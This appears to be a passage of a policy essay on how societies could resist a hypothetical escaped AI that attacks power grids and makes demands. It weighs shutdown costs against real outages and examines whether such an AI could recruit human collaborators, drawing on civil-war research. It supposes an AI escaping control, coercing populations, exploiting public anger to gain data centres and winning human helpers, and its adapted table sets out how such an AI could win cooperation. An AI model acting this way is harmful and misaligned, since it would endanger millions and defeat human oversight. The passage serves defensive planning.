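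Stopping AI development altogether would keep companies from building a more powerful successor that might also escape, which is a strong reason to consider it. But it would not affect copies already running elsewhere, and it could deprive defenders of better tools. In every run of RAND's exercise, at least some participants thought that defending against AI cyberattacks would probably require AI. The advocacy groups are asking to block new models, so defenders could keep using existing ones, but these might not be good enough against an AI that was improving.

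Blame could also damage cooperation between countries. RAND's participants wanted a reliable way to find out who had built or owned the attacking AI, partly so they could rally other countries against a dangerous attacker. But if the AI came from an American company, people in other countries might blame America for the blackouts, and their leaders might find it politically difficult to shut down their own data centres at Washington's request. Americans would probably feel the same about an AI from China. The country that built the AI could reduce this resentment by admitting it early and sharing what it knew, though admitting it would be harder the angrier its own public was.

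The AI might also be able to exploit people's anger at its makers. Suppose it demands data centres belonging to the company that built it. Many people would already want that company to suffer, and the AI could present the handover as a fair penalty. They would feel they were giving up little of their own, so *V*, the value they place on what they would concede, would be low. Their anger would make them more willing to give in, as long as they forgot that the data centres would make the AI stronger. A government could satisfy the same anger by taking control of the data centres and switching off any machines the AI was using. This would punish the company for its carelessness without giving the AI anything.

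## How dependence on the attacked systems changes the choice

Unlike people whose city is bombed, the victims of an AI attack may have to do some of the damage themselves, because stopping the AI could mean switching off networks, data centres or power stations they also need. Gruetzemacher thinks defenders may have to shut down infrastructure indiscriminately if they can't tell which parts the AI depends on. He expects an emergency shutdown of power and production would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

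People have accepted harm from their own side's defence before, as when the Dutch flooded their farmland in 1672 to stop a French army. But a shutdown may make it harder for people to stay angry with the attacker. Their government would announce it, enforce it and decide when to end it, so they might blame the government for what they suffered.

### When a shutdown is worth it

Suppose a shutdown costs *C* per day and lasts *d* days. Let *e* be the chance that it ends the attack, and *D* the damage that people avoid if it does. The shutdown is worth it if

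*e* × *D* > *C* × *d*.

If *C* is 10 and *d* is 14, the shutdown costs 140. If ending the attack would avoid damage of 400, *e* must exceed 140 ÷ 400 = 0.35. If backups such as generators and paper records halve *C*, the shutdown costs 70 and *e* only has to exceed 0.175. A government with good backups could therefore reasonably try a shutdown with a one-in-five chance of working.

The length of the shutdown matters as much as its daily cost:

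| Length | *e* must exceed, if *C* = 10 | *e* must exceed, if *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.175 | 0.0875 |
| 14 days | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| 28 days | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 42 days | Not worth it even if certain to work | 0.525 |

Without backups, a six-week shutdown does more harm than the attack would. This is a serious problem if defenders have to keep the systems off until they have removed the AI, which could take much longer than six weeks.

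Gruetzemacher suggests as a rough rule that a containment measure becomes justified once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measure would cause. By the formula above, this is right only if the measure is certain to work. If it has an even chance of working, the damage it would prevent has to be twice the damage it would cause.

These numbers are invented, and no government could estimate *e* with much confidence, because nobody has tried to stop an AI this way. Still, the formula shows how dependence affects resolve. In the fuller inequality for holding out, the harm from a shutdown is part of *c*, the cost of resisting, and its chance of success is part of *p*, the chance of winning. A damaging shutdown that will probably fail makes the AI's terms look better.

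Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will authorise a shutdown more readily if they know the public can survive it, so he wants governments to secure supplies of food, medicine and power beforehand. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings.

### Power and networks

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. Engineers needed 12 hours to restore it in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. The blackout affected 60 million people and stopped all trains and underground railways (Pastucha, *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, 2025).

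Estimates of what the blackout cost Spain differ by a factor of four. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* uses card payments and cash withdrawals to estimate that household spending fell by 34 percent that day. People made up roughly half of this over the next two days, which left a net loss of about 8 percent of one day's GDP, or less than €400 million. This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that exports, investment and public spending lost nothing. The government's upper estimate was €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). Spain's main business lobby put the loss at €1.6 billion, more than a third of a day's output. The lobby also warned that oil refineries could need a week or more to resume full operation, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

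The daily cost of a power cut probably rises the longer it lasts, so a two-week blackout would cost more than fourteen times as much as a one-day blackout. People can put off buying clothes for a day, and hospitals can run on generators, but after a week the food in freezers has spoiled and the generators need more fuel.

Iran's government cut off most access to the global internet on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked, and began restoring it only after 88 days, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026). During the shutdown, access was at about 1 percent of its pre-war level. SBS (2026) reports that no country had ever had a longer nationwide outage.

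Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct damage from the internet shutdown at $30 million to $40 million a day, and the total at $70 million to $80 million. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) describes how the fact-checking site Factnameh reached a similar direct figure. Factnameh assumed that the digital economy, which makes up about 4 percent of Iran's daily GDP of about $1 billion, stopped completely. Another industry official, quoted in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, estimated only $10 million to $15 million a day, including indirect losses. These estimates range from about 1 to 8 percent of daily output, or $0.9 billion to $7 billion over 88 days. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), who worked on a better method for the Internet Society, warn that such broad GDP estimates may be misleading.

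Kolahi compared the shutdown with the loss of the B1 bridge, which American aircraft had destroyed and which he said would cost $15 million to $20 million to build. By his higher estimate, the shutdown cost Iran the equivalent of four such bridges a day, "and we are doing this ourselves". Kolahi is a lobbyist, but his comparison also applies to a government that shuts down its own networks to stop an AI. Iran's motives were different, since ASL19 says the state wanted to control information about the war. The case is therefore better evidence about costs than about how people would react.

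Some losses also continue after the connection returns, and *C* × *d* would leave those out. *Digital disasters*, a study of accidental breaks in undersea cables between 2008 and 2020, finds large and lasting losses of economic growth in poorly connected countries.

Two software failures show that shorter outages can be expensive too. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that this cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud business lasted about 15 hours and affected nearly 70,000 organisations, according to Claims Journal (2025). Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that American companies lost $500 million to $650 million. One difference is that the CrowdStrike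 failure disabled physical computers, and industries that relied on them took longer to recover. A shutdown that people can reverse from a control room should cost less than one that requires technicians to visit every machine.

### AI at work and in defence

Switching off AI services would do far less immediate harm than switching off the power. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at once on 3 September 2026, which Walker calls unusual (*Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026). Most American employees could have worked through it, because only 16 percent said they used AI at work daily in the third quarter of 2026, while 53 percent used it at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). About a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau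 figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

These figures measure use, and people can use a tool every day and still manage without it. Researchers have to take the tool away to find out whether people depend on it. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy AI users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without it for four working days. The participants worked more slowly, accepted lower standards and abandoned some tasks. They also understood their work better and felt it was more their own, and some who turned to other people found them more helpful than the AI.

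But participants could put things off for four days, and some did. One student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a much larger, unintended test. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of the programming site GitHub. During the ban, experienced developers were about as productive as before, apart from slightly slower work on simple tasks such as debugging, while less experienced ones produced more and better code. But *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier paper on the same ban, found a brief fall in productivity. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, whereas a ban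 today would also affect people who have never worked without AI.

Defence is different because defenders may rely on AI themselves, as Hugging Face did, and can't wait for it to come back. A shutdown that disables the defenders' own AI lowers *e* as well as adding to *C*. Governments could reduce this problem by keeping trusted models on isolated machines that they can leave running during a shutdown.

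### Communications

A shutdown can also cut off the people organising the response. Gruetzemacher suggests that governments may need standing instructions to carry out the most drastic shutdown if nobody can reach the officials who control the infrastructure. This would stop an AI from protecting itself by cutting telephone lines, but an ordinary communications failure might then black out a country. He recognises the danger of false alarms and thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutdowns this severe.

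A better solution is a backup network. During Iran's shutdown, a slow domestic network kept a few basic services and state-controlled messaging running. A similar network could help a government tell people where to find water and when to expect repairs. But ASL19 argues that isolating Iranians also made it easier for the state to control what they believed about the war. People who hear only from their government can't check whether an AI is responsible for their blackout, or whether the repairs are going as well as officials claim.

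Extra connections make outages less harmful, but they also make it harder to disconnect an attacker. In September 2026 Iran's deputy communications minister said that if Starlink, a satellite internet service, spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) calls this an unusually direct statement. If an AI could switch to satellite links, a government trying to isolate it might likewise have to move from an expensive network shutdown to a far more dangerous power cut.

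### Whether reliance erodes the ability to refuse

Refusing may become harder as people rely more on AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI attacking it. Applied to resolve, their argument runs like this:

1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
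2. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI, because those that refuse fall behind.
3. Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over.
4. Switching off AI therefore becomes more and more expensive.
5. People also have less influence over their leaders, who no longer depend so much on their work, taxes or obedience.
6. If an AI then makes demands, refusing will cost people more than it once would have, and they will have less say in the decision.

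Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to oil states, which can neglect their citizens because their money comes from oil. They don't discuss blackmail, but by extension, a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might ignore a public that wanted to hold out. It might also refuse to hand over data centres that the public would gladly give up, because it needed the revenue.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger, in which small disruptions weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. An AI attack could be that event. Gruetzemacher considers a society to have already lost control if it can no longer collectively decide to switch off its AI systems.

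However, people often adapt quickly when they lose a technology. Spanish households made up much of their lost spending within two days, and Italian developers coped without ChatGPT. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) reports that people are using new technology to get around government blackouts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Interruptions may even help firms prepare by showing them what they can't do without.

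Preparation can also greatly reduce losses. *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (2025) models how a solar storm could disrupt New Zealand's power supply. By one method, the estimated loss was about 0.2 percent of GDP without protection and 0.09 percent if the grid already had devices to block the currents such storms cause. These devices wouldn't stop an AI, but the result suggests halving *C* is a realistic aim. After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, recommended measures that it says operators already have the technology to adopt.

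The competition in the second step also discourages preparation, because a company that keeps enough staff to do its work by hand has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025) describes a construction firm that came through the Amazon outage unharmed because it used several cloud providers, which most businesses can't afford. Governments would probably have to require backups or pay for them.

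For now, the evidence favours the view that people can adapt. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, so the economy still depends heavily on people. But they warn of a future in which it doesn't, and tests on people who learned their jobs before AI can't rule that out.

### Who would bear the cost

Losses from a shutdown can differ widely between people even when the average stays the same. Suppose 80 percent of people lose 5 a day and the other 20 percent lose 30, so that the average is still 10, and that ending the attack would save each person 400. The majority would lose 70 in a 14-day shutdown, which is worth it to them if *e* exceeds 0.175. The minority would lose 420, so they should oppose the shutdown even if it is certain to work.

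Compensation could remove this conflict. If each person in the majority paid 5 a day, each person in the minority would receive 20. Everyone would then lose 10 a day, and would support the shutdown if *e* exceeded 0.35. But money could not make up for every loss, such as the loss of electricity to someone who depends on a ventilator at home.

People and businesses hit by outages have borne much of the loss themselves. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the large companies' losses from the CrowdStrike failure. Coyer and Alafriz (2025) note in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* that smaller firms have little power to negotiate better protection from cloud providers. In Iran, Kolahi warned that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin. Only about 3 percent of the country's digital workers had insurance, according to bne IntelliNews'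 *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*.

Iran's shutdown also became more unequal as it went on. Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users for *The price of access*. At first only a few groups, mainly journalists and people with ties to institutions, had fairly open access. Black-market sellers then offered connections for 4 million to 7 million rials per gigabyte, compared with about 100,000 before the war. Telecom companies sold restricted "Pro Internet" SIM cards to selected firms and researchers. Exemptions like these can keep essential services running, but everyone else can see who is spared the hardship. Months later, Digital Impact Lab found Iranians online asking why some institutions stayed connected during cuts.

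None of this shows that unequal losses would split a population over whether to give in, because Iranians could not make that choice. The Ukrainian surveys are a closer comparison, and in them people more affected by the war were less opposed to concessions. An AI could try to widen such a split by restoring power to only some districts. A government could respond by rotating power cuts, compensating those who lost most, and giving generators first to people who would die without power.

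## Whether an AI could find human helpers, and what they would change

Some of the people hurt most by a blackout might want to settle with the AI, and a few might help it. A *collaborator* is anyone who helps the attacker, even under threat or without knowing who they are helping. Someone who publicly argues for handing over the data centres isn't a collaborator, though frightened neighbours may not see the difference.

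Human helpers could give an AI things it lacks, such as a legal identity and the ability to do physical work, which is why Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to seek human allies. But helpers can be found and have a lot to lose if they are punished, so defenders would have some way to act against an AI that relied on them.

### Why people might help

People might help an AI because they believe in its cause, want what it offers, fear it or feel attached to it. Others might help without knowing they were working for an AI.

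A helper's motive affects what would make them stop. A paid helper may quit when the risk outweighs the reward, and a threatened one may need protection. Someone who doesn't know they are helping the AI may only need to be told. People who believe in the AI's cause are harder to dissuade. Those who are attached to a particular AI may want it to stay switched on without wanting it to rule anybody.

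Collaborators have mixed motives. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006) cites Paul Jankowski's study of men who joined the Milice, the French militia that fought the Resistance on the German side. Between a quarter and a third joined to avoid forced labour in Germany. About 10 percent wanted jobs and privileges, 5 percent gave in to family or friends, and only about 5 percent joined out of conviction. The rest had several reasons. These figures come from court records, and men accused of collaborating had reason to deny that they believed in the cause, so the share who joined out of conviction may be too low. Still, some of the other explanations are too odd to look like a legal defence, such as that of a recruit to the French Waffen-SS who said that he had gambled away his week's pay and his mother was threatening to send him to his father.

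### How few might be enough

Active supporters are usually a small minority even in civil wars. Kalyvas cites a "five percent rule" that about one person in twenty actively supports an armed group. In seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962, strong supporters of the two sides together averaged 7 percent of the population. There are exceptions, such as parts of El Salvador where about a third of the peasants who had stayed supported the rebels.

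An AI might need far fewer helpers. The damage informers do depends little on how many there are. In Vietnam, the communist Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a government-controlled hamlet. Opinion polls can't rule out groups this small. If one person in 10,000 were willing to help an AI, a survey of 1,000 people would have less than a 10 percent chance of including any of them.

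The same rarity makes helpers hard to find without harming innocent people, even with a test far more accurate than any real test of loyalty. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 helpers, and a test correctly flags 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 helpers and 9,999 innocent people, so about 99 in every 100 people flagged would be innocent.

Suspicion can therefore do more damage than the helpers themselves. In the Philippines, communist rebels killed hundreds of their own members and supporters between 1986 and 1988 because they feared informers. The stigma of informing can also last for generations. Kalyvas retells a story about drinkers in a County Cork pub who pointed out a middle-aged man as "the informer", although he was born after the Irish Civil War. They meant his father, and they weren't sure what his father had done.

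After an AI attack, suspicion could fall on people who worked for AI companies, anyone known to be fond of a chatbot, or a district that still had electricity. Neighbours who suspect one another are less likely to share food and generators, which makes a long blackout harder to bear.

### Occupied Europe and the likely winner

Most people in German-occupied Europe tried to avoid both collaborating and resisting. Like collaborators, active resisters were a small minority. In France, historians usually put them at no more than a few percent of adults.

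Kalyvas describes how Russian peasants were more willing to work with the Germans while Germany seemed to be winning, and turned towards the Soviet partisans as the Germans failed to defeat them. By 1944, between 10 and 20 percent of the partisans were former collaborators. Others were Soviet soldiers who had been left behind, had married local women and had hoped to sit out the war.

This seems to be strong evidence that people side with the expected winner, but coercion could also explain it. By one estimate, at least 80 percent of those who joined the partisans after the spring of 1942 did so unwillingly or because they had no alternative. As the partisans gained ground, they could force more people to join. Fear of the partisans and belief in a Soviet victory would have grown together, so the totals can't separate their effects.

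Some French people were hostile to the resistance even when an Allied victory looked likely. In December 1943, when Germany was already retreating in the east, French censors around Montpellier opened 4,352 letters that mentioned what the Vichy regime called terrorism. About 91 percent were hostile to the resistance and 3 percent were sympathetic. Some writers may have guessed that censors would read their letters. But people can also dislike armed resistance because they expect to suffer the reprisals.

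If people responded to an AI similarly, the number of helpers would depend on how the conflict was going. An AI that kept the power off despite every repair might attract people who cared nothing for its aims. It might lose those helpers just as quickly if it began losing data centres and they could change sides safely.

### Control without territory

Kalyvas explains collaboration mainly by control. The more firmly an armed group rules an area, the more the people there collaborate with it, largely regardless of whom they preferred before. For example, young Frenchmen who wanted to avoid forced labour tended to join whichever side controlled the area where they lived, which was the Milice in the cities and the Resistance in the countryside. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) ranks Kalyvas's theory among the most influential contributions to the study of civil war.

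The causation may run the other way, because an army finds it easier to control places that already support it. Kalyvas accepts that control and support strengthen each other, but argues that control matters more as a war goes on. His best example is the Vietnamese peasants whom the government moved into camps, many of whom resented the move and came to sympathise with the Vietcong, yet most of whom cooperated with the authorities who ran the camps. Much of his other evidence is anecdotal, though it comes from a great many wars.

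Kalyvas says one side has full control when its troops and officials can move about safely by day and night. A distributed AI has no troops or officials, but it might still have power over money, services or information. Kalyvas lists seven ways in which control produces collaboration, and some of them don't strictly need territory. The right-hand column below extends his list to an AI, which he did not discuss.

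| How control produces collaboration | What an AI without territory could do |
|---|---|
| It makes threats effective | Cut off services, but not arrest or imprison anyone |
| It protects people from the other side | Very little, since the police could still reach its helpers |
| People grow up hearing only one side | Little in a short attack, more if they rely on it for information |
| It makes one side look likely to win | A good deal, if it can switch the power on and off at will |
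| It allows the ruler to provide benefits | Offer money or services, as long as people can still use them |
| It lets the ruler watch people | A good deal while networks are running, much less in a blackout |
| It gives a place a lasting reputation | Make a district look disloyal by sparing it |

The AI's greatest weakness would be in protecting its helpers. In occupied Ukraine, German reports stressed that potential collaborators were exposed to partisan reprisals because no German garrison was nearby. An AI's helpers would be in a similar position, since the government's police would be close by and the AI would not be physically present to protect them.

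An AI would also weaken its own control if it used its main weapon, a blackout. It can watch, pay and instruct people only while they are connected, so it would lose contact with many of the people it wanted to influence. It might leave the power on for some of them, but their lit homes would be easy to notice in a dark city.

If the theory applies at all, most people would keep obeying their government, including many who sympathised with the AI. This could change if officials stopped coming to work or the police could no longer protect anyone. People might then try to satisfy both sides. Vietnamese farmers did this when they attended a communist rally at midnight and voted in the government's election the next morning, and each side counted them as supporters.

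### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Attachment is the motive with the most evidence specific to AI, because OpenAI has twice withdrawn a model that some users loved. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

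In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the campaign's hashtag on X over nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13 percent said the writer depended on it for work, and some did both. Users who felt the company had taken away their choice often wrote about their rights, which Lai thinks helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

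The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public. In a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts written between August 2025 and March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a related model. Users' reasons for keeping the model included the relationship they had built with it and doubts about whether its replacement was good enough. But Wu also searched by hashtag, so neither study can show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

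Other figures suggest that they were rare. When the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). A petition to bring it back had almost 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026), but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

A small share of users can still be a large number of people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". If about a million people were still choosing GPT-4o each day, the petition had roughly one signature for every 48 of them. Signing a petition for an AI is also a much smaller step than breaking the law for one.

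These protesters were customers asking a company to keep selling GPT-4o, which was not attacking anyone, so they weren't collaborators. The episode is more relevant to containment, because defenders might have to switch off systems that people love, including some that had done nothing wrong. A small group got the company to reverse its first withdrawal in August, when it had given users no notice. The company gave about two weeks' notice of the second withdrawal, and by then it had tried to make its newer models warmer. A government might not have two weeks during an attack, but it could explain why it was switching a system off and whether people would get it back.

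### People who have acted for a chatbot

Some people have gone beyond asking for a model back. In 2025 Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to write a forum post called *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She describes users who came to believe they had awakened a distinct personality in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. They posted long manifestos on its behalf, set up websites for it and campaigned for AI rights. Some let the chatbot write nearly everything that appeared under their names.

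The post is a collection of anecdotes. Lopez went looking for such accounts, so the post can't show how many there are, and a reader can't tell from a Reddit account what its owner really believes. She thinks psychosis was the exception and many cases were fairly harmless, though she considers most of the relationships parasitic. One commenter suggests that people acted partly out of altruism and partly because the AI had made them feel important. The second motive would be hard to classify as either attachment or gain.

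A few cases involve violence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide against it and that OpenAI's employees therefore had to die. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, allegedly came to believe that Google's Gemini was his conscious "AI wife" and was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. According to his father's lawsuit, which Fortune (2026) describes, he went to the area with knives to intercept a truck that never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. Google said Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026).

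These are only two cases, and the account of Gavalas consists of allegations that no court has tested yet. Neither shows that an AI was trying to gain power, but they suggest that someone may take serious risks for an AI they believe is suffering. People in that state need help, and a government that treated them as traitors would be cruel and would probably learn little from them.

It may be hard to prevent such beliefs altogether. The paper that quotes Altman uses a mathematical model of conversations with a chatbot that tends to agree with its user. In the model, even perfectly rational users sometimes became confident of something false, and warning them about the flattery made this rarer but did not stop it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that people readily treat non-human things as persons, and that companies can exploit this by designing AI systems to imitate the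 signs of a real relationship.

People can feel sorry for an AI without wanting it to have power. In studies by Lima and colleagues, most people were unwilling to let an AI own property or act independently. Someone might tell a pollster that AI ought to have rights, or even that it would be fine for AI to replace humanity one day, and still do nothing to help it. The Vietnamese peasants in the camps had much stronger sympathies than most people have for software, and few acted on them while the government was in control.

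### Dishonest instructions

Helping an attacker often means doing something dishonest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on dishonesty. In one task, people privately saw a die roll and reported it for money, earning one cent for a one and six cents for a six. They could cheat by reporting a higher number.

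When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. Others handed the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

| How people gave the instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an exact rule for each number | 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

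In these experiments, people cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. This suggests that someone might help an AI do harm if the arrangement let them avoid thinking about the harm. But an AI's helpers would be taking orders, and the experiments tested people who were giving them.

In a later experiment, which is closer to that situation, 390 people wrote instructions for the die task and 975 others received them. The researchers also ran a tax version, in which cheating took money from the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. AI models obeyed about 60 to 95 percent.

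This is fairly good news, as most people refused to do something dishonest for a stranger who was paying them. It also suggests that an AI looking for dishonest help might find other AI systems more compliant than people. But at least a quarter of the fully dishonest instructions to humans worked, and an attacker may need only a few people. The stakes were also tiny. People who would lie about a die for a few cents may refuse to help keep a city's water off, while a threat to their families might make them do things they would not do for any amount of money. Köbis and colleagues also did not test whether people would obey an AI, since all the instructions came from other people.

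### Helpers as a target

An attacker that seeks help must reveal something to the people it asks, and some of them will go to the police. The worse the act, the more people it will probably have to ask. Suppose that one person in ten would report such a request, and that each person decides independently:

| Share of people who would help | Requests needed for at least an even chance of one helper | Chance that somebody reports it |
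|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 27% |
| 5% | 14 | 77% |
| 1% | 69 | More than 99% |

The numbers are invented, and a clever attacker wouldn't choose people at random. People who don't realise what they are doing also won't report it. But the table shows why a task that disgusts almost everyone is hard to arrange in secret. Reports only help if someone reads them promptly, which did not happen with OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. A well-staffed public hotline might do more against an AI's helpers than a lot of surveillance.

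Investigators who find one helper may find others, because people who rent machines or move money leave records, even if the AI leaves few. Helpers can also change sides. Kalyvas describes how defectors bring information, persuade former comrades to follow them and show everyone else that leaving is possible. Between 1942 and 1944, the French Resistance lost more people to betrayal by its own members than to German action. An AI could also lose hidden machines if its helpers betrayed it.

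Finding an AI's helpers may still be slow and expensive. In 1993 Britain's domestic intelligence service was spending 44 percent of its budget on the Irish Republican Army, which had around 600 fighters. Infiltration also doesn't guarantee victory. Afghanistan's communist government had 1,300 agents inside rebel units by 1983, but it eventually lost the war. A captured helper may also know nothing about where most of the AI's copies are. In that case, arresting every helper would deprive the AI of human help, and perhaps of some of its machines, without ending the attack.

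Harsh punishment could also backfire. Kalyvas notes that insurgents often gain recruits after government forces attack civilians indiscriminately. If the police arrested everyone who had signed a petition for a chatbot, some might decide they had nothing to lose by helping it. Governments would do better to reserve severe penalties for people who knowingly did serious harm, and to offer the rest an easy way to quit. The former collaborators among the Soviet partisans show that many people will change sides if the other side accepts them.

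Discovering that some people were helping the AI might make everyone else less willing to concede. The helpers would give the public a human enemy to be angry with, and the West Point cadets who suspected a foreign state still mostly preferred to strike the insurgents in front of them. Catching helpers could also show that the government was making progress, which would sustain people's hope of winning. But nobody seems to have tested whether discovering collaborators has this effect, and it could do the opposite. The first helpers will look like fools or criminals if people think containment is working, but if the AI seems to be winning, they may look like people who accepted its victory early, and others may hurry to do the same.
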